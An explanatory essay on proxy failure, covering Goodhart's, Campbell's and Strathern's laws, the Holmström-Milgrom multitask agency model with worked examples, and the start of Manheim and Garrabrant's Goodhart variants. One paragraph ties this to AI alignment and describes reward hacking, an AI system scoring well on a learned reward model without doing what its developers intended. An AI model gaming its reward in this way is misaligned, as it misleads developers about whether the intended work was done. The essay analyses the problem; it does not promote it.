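# Multitask agency theory and Goodhart's law as accounts of proxy failure

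## What are proxy failure, Goodhart's law and the multitask agency model?

Proxy failure happens when people pursue a measure that stands in for their goal, and doing so stops serving the goal or even harms it. Schools, firms, police forces and central banks have all run into it. One explanation comes from a set of maxims in the social sciences, of which Goodhart's law is the best known. The other is the multitask agency model, a mathematical account of how a worker divides effort among tasks when an employer can measure some of them much better than others. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) built that model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* and introduced it through a dispute about schools.

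The dispute was over whether to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder and care more about how their students did. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity or helping students to speak and write well, and instead drill the narrow basic skills that standardised exams cover. They argued that paying a fixed wage would be better than rewarding only the aspects of achievement that tests can measure.

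This case illustrates most of the subject's terms. The school authority is the principal, the party that delegates a task and sets the reward. The teacher is the agent, who acts and responds to the reward. The goal is what the authority wants, in this case well-educated children, whether or not anyone can measure it. The test score is the proxy, the measure the authority uses in place of the goal. Incentive strength, which economists write as α, is how much the teacher's pay rises for each extra point of the score, so a fixed wage means α is zero.

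A proxy can be poor because of noise or distortion. Noise is random error that the agent does not control, such as a student having a cold on the day of the exam. Distortion is a mismatch between how the agent's actions affect the proxy and how they affect the goal. For example, a week of practice on the exam's question formats may raise the score a lot but hardly improve the child's education. If the teacher's pay depends on the score, distortion gives her a reason to teach badly, while noise only turns part of her pay into a gamble, which she may dislike.

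Holmström and Milgrom illustrate what testing can do with a case of fraud. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to questions on the statewide basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating. But the opponents' argument against the bonus does not depend on cheating, because an honest teacher who responds to the money will still move hours from discussion to drill. Policing the exam can address fraud, but it cannot prevent this shift in teaching.

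### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks, including Britain's, tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money in the economy. This quantity can be measured as cash alone or as cash plus various kinds of bank deposit, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. This led him to propose, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that "any observed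 statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Goodhart describes the line as humorous and based on some limited observation, with no deeper analysis behind it. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. The observation could have a more mundane explanation. Anyone who picks the steadiest-looking of several relationships is also partly picking the luckiest one, and should expect it to prove somewhat less steady even if nobody reacts to the choice. But this effect would only bring the chosen relationship back to the level of the others, and Goodhart thought that it did worse than the others.

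The Lucas critique, named after the American economist Robert Lucas, provides the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. According to the critique, forecasts of a new policy's effects from past data go wrong because people change their decisions when the policy changes. Goodhart accepts this as the core of his own law but thinks the law is somewhat more general. He points out that authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may change their own conduct or deliberately ignore manipulation of the figure by the people they regulate.

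Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar idea through his work on evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's talk. His claim, now called Campbell's law, is that the more officials rely on an indicator for social decisions, the more tempted people are to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that officials set it up to track.

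Campbell's police example illustrates both parts. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Officers could inflate the figure by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once they had solved the crime. Plea-bargaining distorted justice as well as the figure. Campbell relied here on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed.

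Campbell also described a school case, some fifteen years before Holmström and Milgrom described theirs. In an experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They argued that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal, which amounted to denying that there was any goal apart from the proxy. Campbell thought achievement tests might well be good indicators when teachers taught normally and aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the aim.

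Campbell himself called his evidence mostly anecdotal. The closest thing he had to a controlled comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though officials took elaborate precautions with the vote count and very few with the census. He thought people were right to trust the census more, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two cases, and elections differ from censuses in many other ways.

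The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. She wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the growing inspection of British universities. She took up the law from Hoskin (1996), who had given it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, a history of holding people to account by numbers. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anybody can learn from a 2.1 about the individual student.

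Goodhart regards Strathern's version as a restatement of his own idea. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) split the law into four variants and note that people have read it more broadly than its original wording. This broader reading hides differences between the three claims. Goodhart's is about a statistical regularity, which holds until someone tries to use it for control. The more serious part of Campbell's is about harm to a social process, such as policing or teaching. Strathern's is about whether a measure is still a good measure.

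One of these can happen without the others, as an example in the American journal Education Next shows. Suppose that a new high-stakes test leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Differences in scores between schools and between students should still closely track differences in true achievement. The regularity has not collapsed, and the scores are still a good measure for ranking schools, so Strathern's sentence does not apply either. Yet every school has lost three weeks of class time to activities that build few lasting skills. This is the sort of damage that worried Campbell, and an official could not detect it by checking only the correlation between scores and achievement.

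A measure can also get worse while the thing it measures improves. A 2.1 might stop distinguishing between students because nearly all of them had worked harder and learned more. Proxy failure is about what happens to the goal, so it is closest to Campbell's concern. Whether the correlation between proxy and goal holds or breaks is therefore not enough to show whether the proxy has failed.

### The multitask idea in plain words

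Holmström and Milgrom started from a different puzzle, which was why so many employment contracts set a fixed wage and why incentives are so much weaker inside firms than in markets. In the economic theory they inherited, pay both rewards work and divides risk between employer and worker. Tying pay to results gets more effort out of people, but results depend partly on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk has to be compensated for bearing it. This explains why an employer might soften incentives, but it does not explain either pattern very well.

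They changed the model by giving the agent several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Pay then also directs the agent's attention among them. If a factory pays by the piece and can measure quantity more easily than quality, workers may make more pieces of lower quality. If the factory ensures quality, workers may instead neglect or abuse shared machines.

The teacher has limited attention, and each hour of drill makes it harder to find an hour for discussion. A bonus on test scores raises what she earns from drill but not from discussion, which nobody can score, so she shifts hours towards drill. Economists call this effort substitution. The authority can't offset it with a second bonus for discussion because it has no measure to base one on. Through pay, it can only weaken the bonus on test scores.

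This leads to the central result, that the case for rewarding any one task weakens as the tasks that compete with it become harder to measure. In some circumstances the best contract pays a fixed wage, even though the test accurately measures basic skills. This is very different from the collapse of a statistical regularity. In the model, an hour of drill adds as much to the score after the bonus is introduced as it did before, and the problem is entirely how teachers divide their time.

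The result depends on assumptions that a reader might question. Holmström and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without a financial incentive. If they would not, a fixed wage would produce very little of it. The argument also requires the tasks to compete. If time spent on basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, the conclusion reverses and the bonus becomes more attractive.

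Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics, partly for this work. His prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), described a move from models that looked narrowly at pay for performance to models in which employees have many tasks and firms use much besides money to steer them. He still used the example of teachers, whose effort, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the lecture, would be more balanced if their salary did not depend on test scores.

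### Three tests of what the model added

The school dispute is a slightly awkward example for the theory, because opponents of test-based pay had already concluded without any mathematics that a fixed wage was better. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their result agrees with these critics. So it is fair to ask what the mathematics was for, and three tests help to answer that.

The first test is whether the model yielded a prediction that Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's slogans do not make. One possible example involves two school districts that use the same test, which is equally accurate in both, but only one can also reliably grade essays and class discussion. The model implies that this district can safely offer a larger bonus for test scores. The slogans give no reason to expect this difference.

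The second question is whether the model yielded a remedy that the slogans do not suggest. Holmström and Milgrom propose, for instance, that one teacher might teach basic skills and another higher-order thinking, so that a bonus for teaching basic skills draws no effort away from teaching higher-order thinking.

The third test is whether Holmström and Milgrom's model led to research that uses it in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Developers often train a system against a reward model, a learned function that scores the system's outputs and so serves as a proxy for what people want. When the system scores well without doing what the developers intended, researchers call it reward hacking. This clearly resembles the teacher's case, so a paper can easily cite Holmström and Milgrom in its introduction without using their model. A rough check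 is whether any of the paper's results would be lost if the model were removed.

Goodhart's law could be true of every target ever set and still fail all three. Goodhart's wording, that a regularity "will tend to collapse", doesn't specify when, by how much or under what conditions. A central bank that believed him would still not know which measure of money would fail first, or how hard it could push before that happened. If a relationship survived twenty years of targeting, a defender of the law could reply that the pressure had been too light.

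Accepting that the slogan is true also doesn't settle what to do. Campbell said that many commentators, including himself, assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but he also mentioned an earlier writer who doubted it. Both men could fully accept Campbell's law and still disagree about this. Similarly, an AI researcher can agree with Strathern's sentence and run the same experiment she would have run without it.

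## How does the multitask agency model work?

Holmström and Milgrom could work out how strongly an employer should tie pay to a proxy because they specified what each side wants, what the employer can observe and how the worker responds to pay. The calculus is fairly elementary, and the teacher on a test-score bonus can again serve as the agent.

### Effort, cost and pay

The teacher chooses how much effort to put into each of her tasks. Let t₁ be her effort on basic skills, or drill for short, and t₂ her effort on class discussion. With n tasks, her efforts form a vector t = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ). She bears the cost of her efforts, C(t), and the school authority receives the benefit, B(t), both measured in money. Holmström and Milgrom assume that as she does more, costs rise at an increasing rate and benefits rise at a decreasing rate.

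The authority does not see t. It sees a signal,

x = μ(t) + ε,

where μ(t) is the score that her efforts would produce on average and ε is noise with a mean of zero and a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If there are several signals, x is a vector as well, and a matrix Σ holds the variances of the noise terms and their covariances. An unmeasured task is then one whose signal has infinite variance. Nothing in the set-up requires B to be part of x, so the authority may never observe what it gains from her work. This is how the model keeps the goal separate from the proxy, and many earlier models did not do so.

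Pay w is a linear function of the signal x, w = αx + β, where α is the strength of the incentive and β is the base salary. With several signals, each has its own α, and the bonus is the sum of each signal times its α.

The teacher dislikes risk, to a degree that the model sums up in a number r. Given normal noise and a particular (exponential) utility function, she values the contract as much as a certain payment of

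αμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rσ²α²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is her expected pay, minus the cost of her effort, minus a premium for bearing risk. The premium grows with the square of α, so doubling the bonus rate quadruples it. For several signals the premium becomes ½rα'Σα, which is the same thing with the variance of her total pay in place of σ²α².

The authority does not mind risk, so it cares only about its expected profit, B(t) − αμ(t) − β. Adding the two sides together gives the joint surplus:

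B(t) − C(t) − ½rα'Σα.

Expected pay cancels out of the surplus because the teacher receives exactly what the authority pays. The base salary β only determines how the two divide the surplus. The authority can set β just high enough for the teacher to take the job and keep the rest of the surplus, so it wants the surplus to be as large as possible.

What the authority can't do is choose t. It chooses α, and then the teacher chooses the efforts that suit her. If effort is in units such that μ(t) = t, which Holmström and Milgrom show costs no generality, her choice satisfies

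αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

for every task i that she does at all. Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, meaning the cost of doing slightly more of it. So she works on each task up to the point where a little more would cost her as much as it would earn. For discussion, which earns her nothing, she stops where the marginal cost reaches zero. She will therefore hold some discussions only if she likes doing so up to a point.

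### Why a straight line?

The model assumes that pay is linear, which Holmström and Milgrom themselves call seemingly ad hoc. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that some other contracts do better than the best linear one when the agent acts only once (recounted in Gibbons 2001, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*). One such contract pays a good wage if the result clears a threshold and a terrible one if it does not. With a suitable threshold, the agent works hard for fear of missing it but almost always clears it, so he bears hardly any risk.

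Holmström and Milgrom had replied in a 1987 article, in which the agent acts continuously through the year and watches his results accumulate. Under their assumptions, the best contract is linear in the final total. A bonus for reaching a threshold works badly for such an agent, because he can stop working on the day he passes it. Gibbons thinks that these assumptions are quite strong and that the result's main value was to draw attention to this sort of gaming.

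The model therefore best fits piece rates and sales commissions, where results build up over a month or a year of steady work. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this, and admit that they also apply the model more widely because it is easy to use. For proxy failure, however, the shape of the pay scheme is secondary. A threshold gives people a reason to time their effort around it, and changing the pay scheme can fix that, but it can't make a test of basic skills measure the quality of a discussion.

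### The best bonus when one task has no measure

Suppose first that the tasks do not affect each other's costs and that the noise in one signal is unrelated to the noise in another. The best bonus for each task is then

αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the marginal benefit of the task and Cᵢᵢ is how fast its marginal cost rises. Without noise, the bonus equals the full marginal benefit. Noise and dislike of risk reduce it. So does a steeply rising marginal cost, because effort then responds little to money and the authority would be exposing the teacher to risk for a small return. This is in essence what the older one-task theory gave. The authority could set the test bonus without giving any thought to discussion.

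When the tasks interact, the term C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of discussion raises the marginal cost of drill, which always equals how much an extra unit of drill raises the marginal cost of discussion. The tasks compete for her time or energy if C₁₂ is positive, and doing one makes the other easier if it is negative.

The authority has a test but no measure of discussion, so the teacher sets C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. Suppose that the authority raises α a little and she responds with one more small unit of drill. The marginal cost of discussion goes up by C₁₂, and to bring it back to zero she has to cut discussion by C₁₂/C₂₂. The authority gains B₁ from the drill but loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ from the missing discussion. The teacher bears an extra cost of α for the drill, while the small cut in discussion neither costs nor saves her anything, because its marginal cost was zero. The surplus therefore rises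 by

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α

before counting risk.

To get that unit of drill, the authority has to raise α by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. The first term is the ordinary rise in the marginal cost of drill, and the second is the relief she gets from adjusting discussion. Each unit of increase in α adds rσ²α to the risk premium. At the best α the gain just balances the added risk:

B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α = rσ²α(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).

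Solving for α gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula for one measured and one unmeasured task:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The numerator is the value of drill to the authority minus the value of the discussion it displaces. The denominator is the allowance for risk, and it is always at least 1. So noise can shrink the bonus, but no finite amount can bring it to zero or turn it negative. Only effort substitution, which affects the numerator, can do that. A more reliable test only lowers the denominator, so an authority that buys one to fix a bad bonus scheme wastes its money if the numerator is zero.

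The teacher's response depends on whether the two kinds of teaching help or hinder each other in her own working day. Children who know the basics may well get more out of discussion, but the teacher doesn't receive that benefit, so it doesn't affect how she divides her time. The formula has no separate term for it, and it matters only through the sizes of B₁ and B₂.

The formula also holds only if she does some of both tasks. If even the first bit of effort on a task is unpleasant, so that its marginal cost starts at some c above zero, she will make no effort on it unless the authority sets α to at least c, which costs at least ½rσ²c² in risk premium. Incentives therefore have a fixed cost, and the authority may do better to leave a minor task out of the bonus scheme.

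### A worked example

Holmström and Milgrom give the formula without numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Let the teacher's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + θt₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The number θ sets the interaction, with a positive θ meaning that the tasks compete. The last two terms give her some liking for both tasks, so she will do a certain amount of each on a fixed wage. Let the benefit be B = t₁ + b₂t₂, so that b₂ is the value of a unit of discussion when a unit of drill is worth 1. (B is a straight line here, but the curvature of C is enough to give a single best answer.) Finally, let rσ² = 1. The formula then reduces to

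α = (1 − θb₂) / (2 − θ²).

| θ | b₂ | Drill and discussion on a fixed wage | Best α | Drill at best α | Discussion at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 0.67 each | 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| ½ | 2 | 0.67 each | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ½ | 3 | 0.67 each | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| −½ | 1 | 2 each | 0.86 | 3.14 | 2.57 |

With θ = ½, each extra unit of drill reduces discussion by half a unit. If discussion is worth the same as drill, the gain outweighs the loss, and the best bonus is 0.29. If discussion is worth twice as much, the gain and the loss cancel, and the best contract is a fixed wage. The bonus stays at zero even if the test measures drill perfectly, because removing the noise changes only the denominator of the bonus formula, and the numerator is still zero.

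When the tasks help each other, with θ = −½, a bonus on drill also leads the teacher to do more discussion, even though discussion earns no bonus. This may be the case for a primary teacher whose pupils discuss books more readily once they can read fluently. In the model, discussion rises from 2 to about 2.57, and the best bonus is 0.86, well above the ½ that would be best if the tasks did not interact. So a test's omission of something is not by itself a reason for weak incentives.

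In the same example, an authority that ignored discussion would use the one-task formula and set α at ½. With θ = ½, drill and average test scores then double, with drill rising from 0.67 to 1.33, while discussion halves. The effect on the benefit B depends on b₂, the value of discussion. If discussion is worth the same as drill, B rises from 1.33 to 1.67. If it is worth twice as much, B stays at 2, and if it is worth three times as much, B falls from 2.67 to 2.33. Test scores are the same in all three cases. In the middle case, the authority also has to compensate the teacher for longer hours and riskier pay, so the surplus drops from 2.67 to about 2.38 even though the children are no worse off.

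Even when a fixed wage is the best contract available, it can produce much less surplus than perfect measurement would allow. With θ = ½ and b₂ = 2, an authority that could measure both tasks perfectly would still want 0.67 of drill, but it would want 2.67 of discussion, four times what it gets under the fixed wage. The surplus would be 4.67 rather than 2.67.

Putting a measure on discussion changes the right bonus for drill. Keep θ = ½ and b₂ = 2, and let the authority grade discussion with some noise. Holmström and Milgrom's general formula for any number of signals is

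α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B',

where [Cᵢⱼ] is the table of all the cost interactions, I is the identity matrix and B' lists the marginal benefits. With perfect grading of discussion, the best bonus on the test is ½. With grading as noisy as the test, it is 0.27, and with ten times the variance it is 0.05. With no grading it is zero. The test itself is equally accurate throughout. This is the arithmetic behind the earlier prediction about two school districts.

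The negative bonus in the table would pay a teacher to lower her students' scores, which no school does. In principle, a penalty on drill would push her towards discussion. But she could also lower the scores without effort, by telling students to leave the last page blank, and collect the money while teaching as before. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when an agent can always lower his measured results without effort, negative incentives are useless and the best remaining choice is zero. In the example, a fixed wage is then best for every b₂ of 2 or more, not only for the value where the numerator is zero.

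The terms −t₁ − t₂ represent the assumption that teachers do some unmeasured work without extra pay. Without these terms, and with θ = ½ and b₂ = 2 unchanged, the teacher holds no discussions under any contract that pays only for test scores, so the bonus has nothing to displace. The problem reduces to a single task, and the best α rises from 0 to ½. Holmström and Milgrom note that the older theory could leave out voluntary effort because it doesn't affect the best contract in a one-task model.

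### Proposition 1: a fixed wage for a builder

Holmström and Milgrom prove one of their results for a home renovation. They were puzzled that renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, when delays are frequent and very disruptive for the family, and such bonuses are common in commercial construction. They argue that commercial buildings are more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check the quality of the work, while a homeowner can't measure things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice.

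Let t₁ be the attention that the builder gives to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, perhaps with noise, and t₂ the attention that he gives to care and courtesy, which the homeowner can't. (Holmström and Milgrom number the two the other way round at this point.) The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The builder's cost depends only on his total attention, t₁ + t₂. An hour is an hour, whatever he spends it on.
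- He is content to work up to some total t̄ without extra pay. His cost is lowest at exactly that total.
- Both kinds of attention are valuable to the homeowner, but without any care the job is worth nothing: B(t₁, 0) = 0, however punctual the builder is.

By Proposition 1, the best linear contract then pays a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof compares zero, positive and negative values of α.

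With α = 0, the builder works for a total of t̄ and doesn't care how he splits it, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The homeowner asks for the split that maximises B, which gives a benefit above zero. The surplus is that benefit minus C(t̄).

When α is above zero, only time spent on punctuality raises his pay, but an hour on either task costs him the same. He therefore spends no time on care, and B is zero. The surplus is then −C minus any risk premium. Since C is lowest at t̄, the surplus is at most −C(t̄), which is less than the surplus under the fixed wage.

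If α is negative, he ignores punctuality and puts all of t̄ into care. The homeowner could ask for the same split under a fixed wage and pay no risk premium, so a negative α can't be better than a fixed wage.

Risk enters the argument only through the premium, which counts against every contract except the fixed wage. If r is zero, the premium disappears and the rest of the argument still holds. In the older theory, by contrast, a builder who did not mind risk was the easy case, because the owner could give him full incentives by letting him keep the whole value of the result. Here the owner cannot do that, because nobody can measure what the finished job is worth to the family.

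The proof depends on the assumption that the job is worthless without care. Suppose instead that the benefit is B = t₁ + b₂t₂, so that a punctual but careless job is worth something, and that the cost is ½T² − T, where T is total attention. On a fixed wage, the builder then volunteers one unit of work. If b₂ is 1.2, the owner asks him to spend it all on care and gets a surplus of 1.7. With a noiseless bonus of α = 1, he works two units, all on punctuality, and the surplus is 2. The bonus produces a larger surplus because he works twice as long, even though an hour of care is worth more than an hour of punctuality. The fixed wage produces a larger surplus only when b₂ exceeds 1.5.

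Whether real jobs resemble the proposition therefore depends on how bad the result would be if the unmeasured part of the work were not done at all. It would be very bad in the case of a surgeon or an airline mechanic, but a farmer who pays fruit pickers by the kilo may well accept a few bruised apples.

Two other features of the proof are hard to take literally. The first is that a builder on a fixed wage is indifferent to how he spends his time and does whatever the owner prefers. A real builder may enjoy fine joinery and hate telephoning the client, and so neglect the client even without a bonus scheme. The second is that a bonus of a penny a day for punctuality would make the builder stop taking any care over his work, because the two activities are perfect substitutes for him. Nobody behaves like that, and the worked example, where drill displaces discussion at a steady rate of a half,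 is more believable. The sudden jump in the model is best read as the extreme case of effort substitution.

Later work suggests that abrupt changes may not be limited to this proof. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) studied agents such as a manager who oversees several projects, with tasks that could be substitutes or complements. They found that the best incentive schemes in their setting are generally "fragile" to small changes, and that agents can concentrate too much effort on some tasks.

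Holmström and Milgrom question their own building example in a footnote, noting that homeowners often change the design halfway through. Such changes would void a completion date, which would explain the missing clauses without any reference to quality. The proposition is mathematically sound either way. They also used the same reasoning to study who should own equipment, how to group tasks into jobs and when to restrict a worker's outside activities.

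### Distortion

Effort substitution depends on C₁₂, the interaction between tasks, but a proxy can also fail when the tasks do not interact. Steven Kerr collected examples in his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons admits some embarrassment that the classic agency model could not even express the idea in that title, because in that model the principal rewards what it wants, apart from noise.

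The economist George Baker modelled the problem in a 1992 article. His agent acts differently in different circumstances, and the measure gives some circumstances the wrong weight. Holmström and Milgrom, who discuss an earlier version of the article, note that this is mathematically the same as an agent with several tasks. Most economists now use a simpler version from Feltham and Xie (1994). According to Schnedler's *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (2006), Feltham and Xie took Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem and added the assumptions of linear pay, exponential utility and normal noise from an existing one-task model.

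In this version the agent chooses actions a = (a₁, a₂, …). The goal and the proxy are both weighted sums of the actions:

goal = f·a, proxy = g·a + noise.

The vector f lists the effect of each action on the goal, and g lists the effect of each action on the proxy. To calculate f·a, multiply the matching entries and add the results, so with two actions f·a is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The cost is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared actions, so every action is equally costly and none affects the cost of any other.

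The agent earns αgᵢ for each unit of action i, and its marginal cost is aᵢ, so he sets a = αg. His actions thus point exactly in the direction of the proxy. The principal can make him go further or less far along that line by changing α, but it can't turn him. The surplus is

αf·g − ½α²g·g − ½rσ²α²,

and the best α is

α = f·g / (g·g + rσ²).

Substituting this back gives a surplus of ½(f·g)² / (g·g + rσ²). If the principal could choose the actions directly, it would choose a = f and get a surplus of ½f·f. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, divides one by the other and splits the ratio into two factors:

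share of the best surplus = cos²(angle between f and g) × g·g / (g·g + rσ²).

The angle represents distortion, and the other factor represents noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) likewise describes performance measures by two parameters, called distortion and risk.

If f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), both actions serve the goal but the proxy measures only the first. The angle between the vectors is 45 degrees and its squared cosine is ½, so even without noise the principal gets half of the best possible surplus. The best α is 1, and the agent sets a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. If the vectors are swapped, only the first action serves the goal but the proxy measures both. The angle is the same, so the principal again loses half of the best possible surplus, but the best α is ½ and the agent puts as much effort into the useless action as into the useful one.

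In one of these cases the agent neglects work that nobody pays him for, and in the other he does unnecessary work. Sears, the American retailer, had the second problem when it paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons reports that the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. The best α differs between the two cases even though the distortion is the same, so the strength of the incentives is not a reliable sign of how distorted the measure is.

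The value of α depends partly on the scale of the proxy. If an exam is marked out of 1,000 instead of 100, the bonus per point should be a tenth as large, and nothing else changes. The angle does not depend on scale, so it describes the quality of a measure better than α does.

A proxy can correlate closely with the goal and still be a poor basis for incentives, a point Gibbons credits to Baker. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together closely because booms and recessions affect both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on earnings has no reason to invest for the long run. The correlation comes from the booms and recessions, while the angle depends only on how the manager's actions affect earnings and share price. This is why, as noted earlier, an official can't detect proxy failure just by checking a correlation.

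Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, which seems too strong as a general statement. In Budde's formula the two factors multiply, so which matters more depends on their sizes. With g = (1, 0) and rσ² = 1, noise halves the surplus, as does a 45-degree angle, and together they cut it to a quarter. Noise stops mattering when the agent doesn't mind risk, as a large supplier might not, and this is the case Gibbons had in mind.

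Because a = αg, the goal equals αf·g, so it keeps rising with α as long as the angle between f and g is below 90 degrees. The surplus, however, eventually falls. With f = (1, 1), g = (1, 0) and no noise, the surplus is α − ½α², which peaks at α = 1 and returns to zero at α = 2. Beyond that it is negative, and the principal is paying for effort that costs more than it is worth. The goal itself falls as the proxy rises only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees, which means that the effort that raises the proxy does more harm than good.

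Neither distortion nor the failure in Proposition 1 requires an agent who dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom also show that manipulation can replace noise in their model. If an agent can waste resources on manipulating the figures, the principal has to balance that waste against the real work that the bonus brings. With a suitable cost of manipulation, the best α is exactly the same as with random error.

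### How effort substitution and distortion combine

Distortion and effort substitution are easy to confuse because the standard example of each involves a task that the proxy leaves out. In the teacher example with b₂ = 2, the goal weights are f = (1, 2) and the proxy weights are g = (1, 0), so the proxy is badly distorted however the tasks interact. If θ = 0, there is no effort substitution, and the best bonus is ½. The teacher holds as many discussions with the bonus as without it, so the authority misses the chance to encourage more of them but does no harm. If θ = ½, f and g are unchanged, but the best bonus falls to zero entirely because of effort substitution.

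Conversely, distortion can waste effort without harming any valuable task. A teacher with free afternoons can add an hour of practice on exam formats after school and still hold her usual classroom discussions. A teacher with a full timetable who cancels a discussion to fit in the same practice both wastes effort and neglects a valuable task. The two classes could have identical test scores, so the authority would have to look at how the teachers spend their time to tell the two cases apart.

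Budde combines both mechanisms in one number. He lets the tasks interact in the cost function and measures the angle between the efforts the principal would like and the efforts the agent chooses, instead of the angle between f and g. The two angles are the same when the tasks are equally costly and do not interact, but otherwise they can differ a lot. In his example, the tasks help each other, only one of them serves the goal, and the proxy counts both. The angle between f and g implies that the principal can get half of the best surplus, but the true figure is three quarters, because some of the "useless" effort makes the useful effort easier.

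The teacher's case works the same way. Suppose discussion and drill are equally valuable and there is no noise. Of the surplus that incentives can add to what a fixed wage already gives, a bonus on the test achieves half if the tasks do not interact, three quarters if they help each other with θ = −½, and a quarter if they compete with θ = ½. When b₂ is 2 and θ is ½, the share is zero. The efforts that the bonus adds are then at a right angle, in Budde's cost-adjusted sense, to the efforts that the authority wants, which is equivalent to the numerator in Holmström and Milgrom's formula being zero.

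This dependence on costs makes it hard to choose a proxy by inspecting f and g. Schnedler proves that, of two measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the one that points in the same direction as the goal is always better only if all tasks are exactly equally costly and do not affect each other. Otherwise, the best measure for a given ratio may even point almost at a right angle to the goal. In Budde's example, a perfectly aligned measure and a distorted one have the same nominal signal-to-noise ratio, but the agent's effort moves the distorted one more strongly relative to its noise once the interaction between the tasks is taken into account. The distorted measure is then the better choice for the principal if the agent is sufficiently averse to risk (r above 2 in the example).

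A distorted measure can beat a perfectly aligned one only if the measures are noisy and the agent is risk-averse. If either condition is missing, the aligned measure always achieves the full surplus. When both hold, the principal can provide only limited incentives and may do better to direct them where the agent responds most. Even an employer who knows exactly what it wants and what its measure picks up can't tell how well the measure will work without knowing which tasks its workers find hard and which tasks interfere with each other.

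## What do the four variants of Goodhart's law say?

The multitask agency model describes people who respond to pay, but a proxy can mislead even when nobody responds to it. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some tall people who play badly, whether or not the players knew he was measuring height. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant (2017) argued that Goodhart's law covers several phenomena and described four mechanisms by which a proxy breaks down when someone optimises for it. Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, later wrote up the taxonomy in more detail with David Manheim's help (MIRI, *New paper*, 2018).

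Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a system that can be in many states. The principal, whom they call the regulator, values state s at G(s), the goal, but can act only on M(s), the proxy. In the simplest case, the principal sets a threshold c and accepts only the states where M(s) ≥ c. For the coach, the states are the people who turn up for a trial, and c is his minimum height. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse.

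Selection of this kind is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant arises only if the principal intervenes by changing something in the system instead of choosing among the available states. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals.

### Regressional Goodhart

In the simple model the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise,

M = G + X.

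A very high M usually means that G and X are both high, so anyone who selects on M selects for luck as well as merit. Suppose that G and X are independent and both standard normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the proxy comes out at m, then G and X must add up to m, and because they have the same distribution there is no reason to credit either with more than half. Hence

E[G | M = m] = m/2.

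An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the variances differ, the expected true value is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)), which shrinks as the proxy gets noisier.

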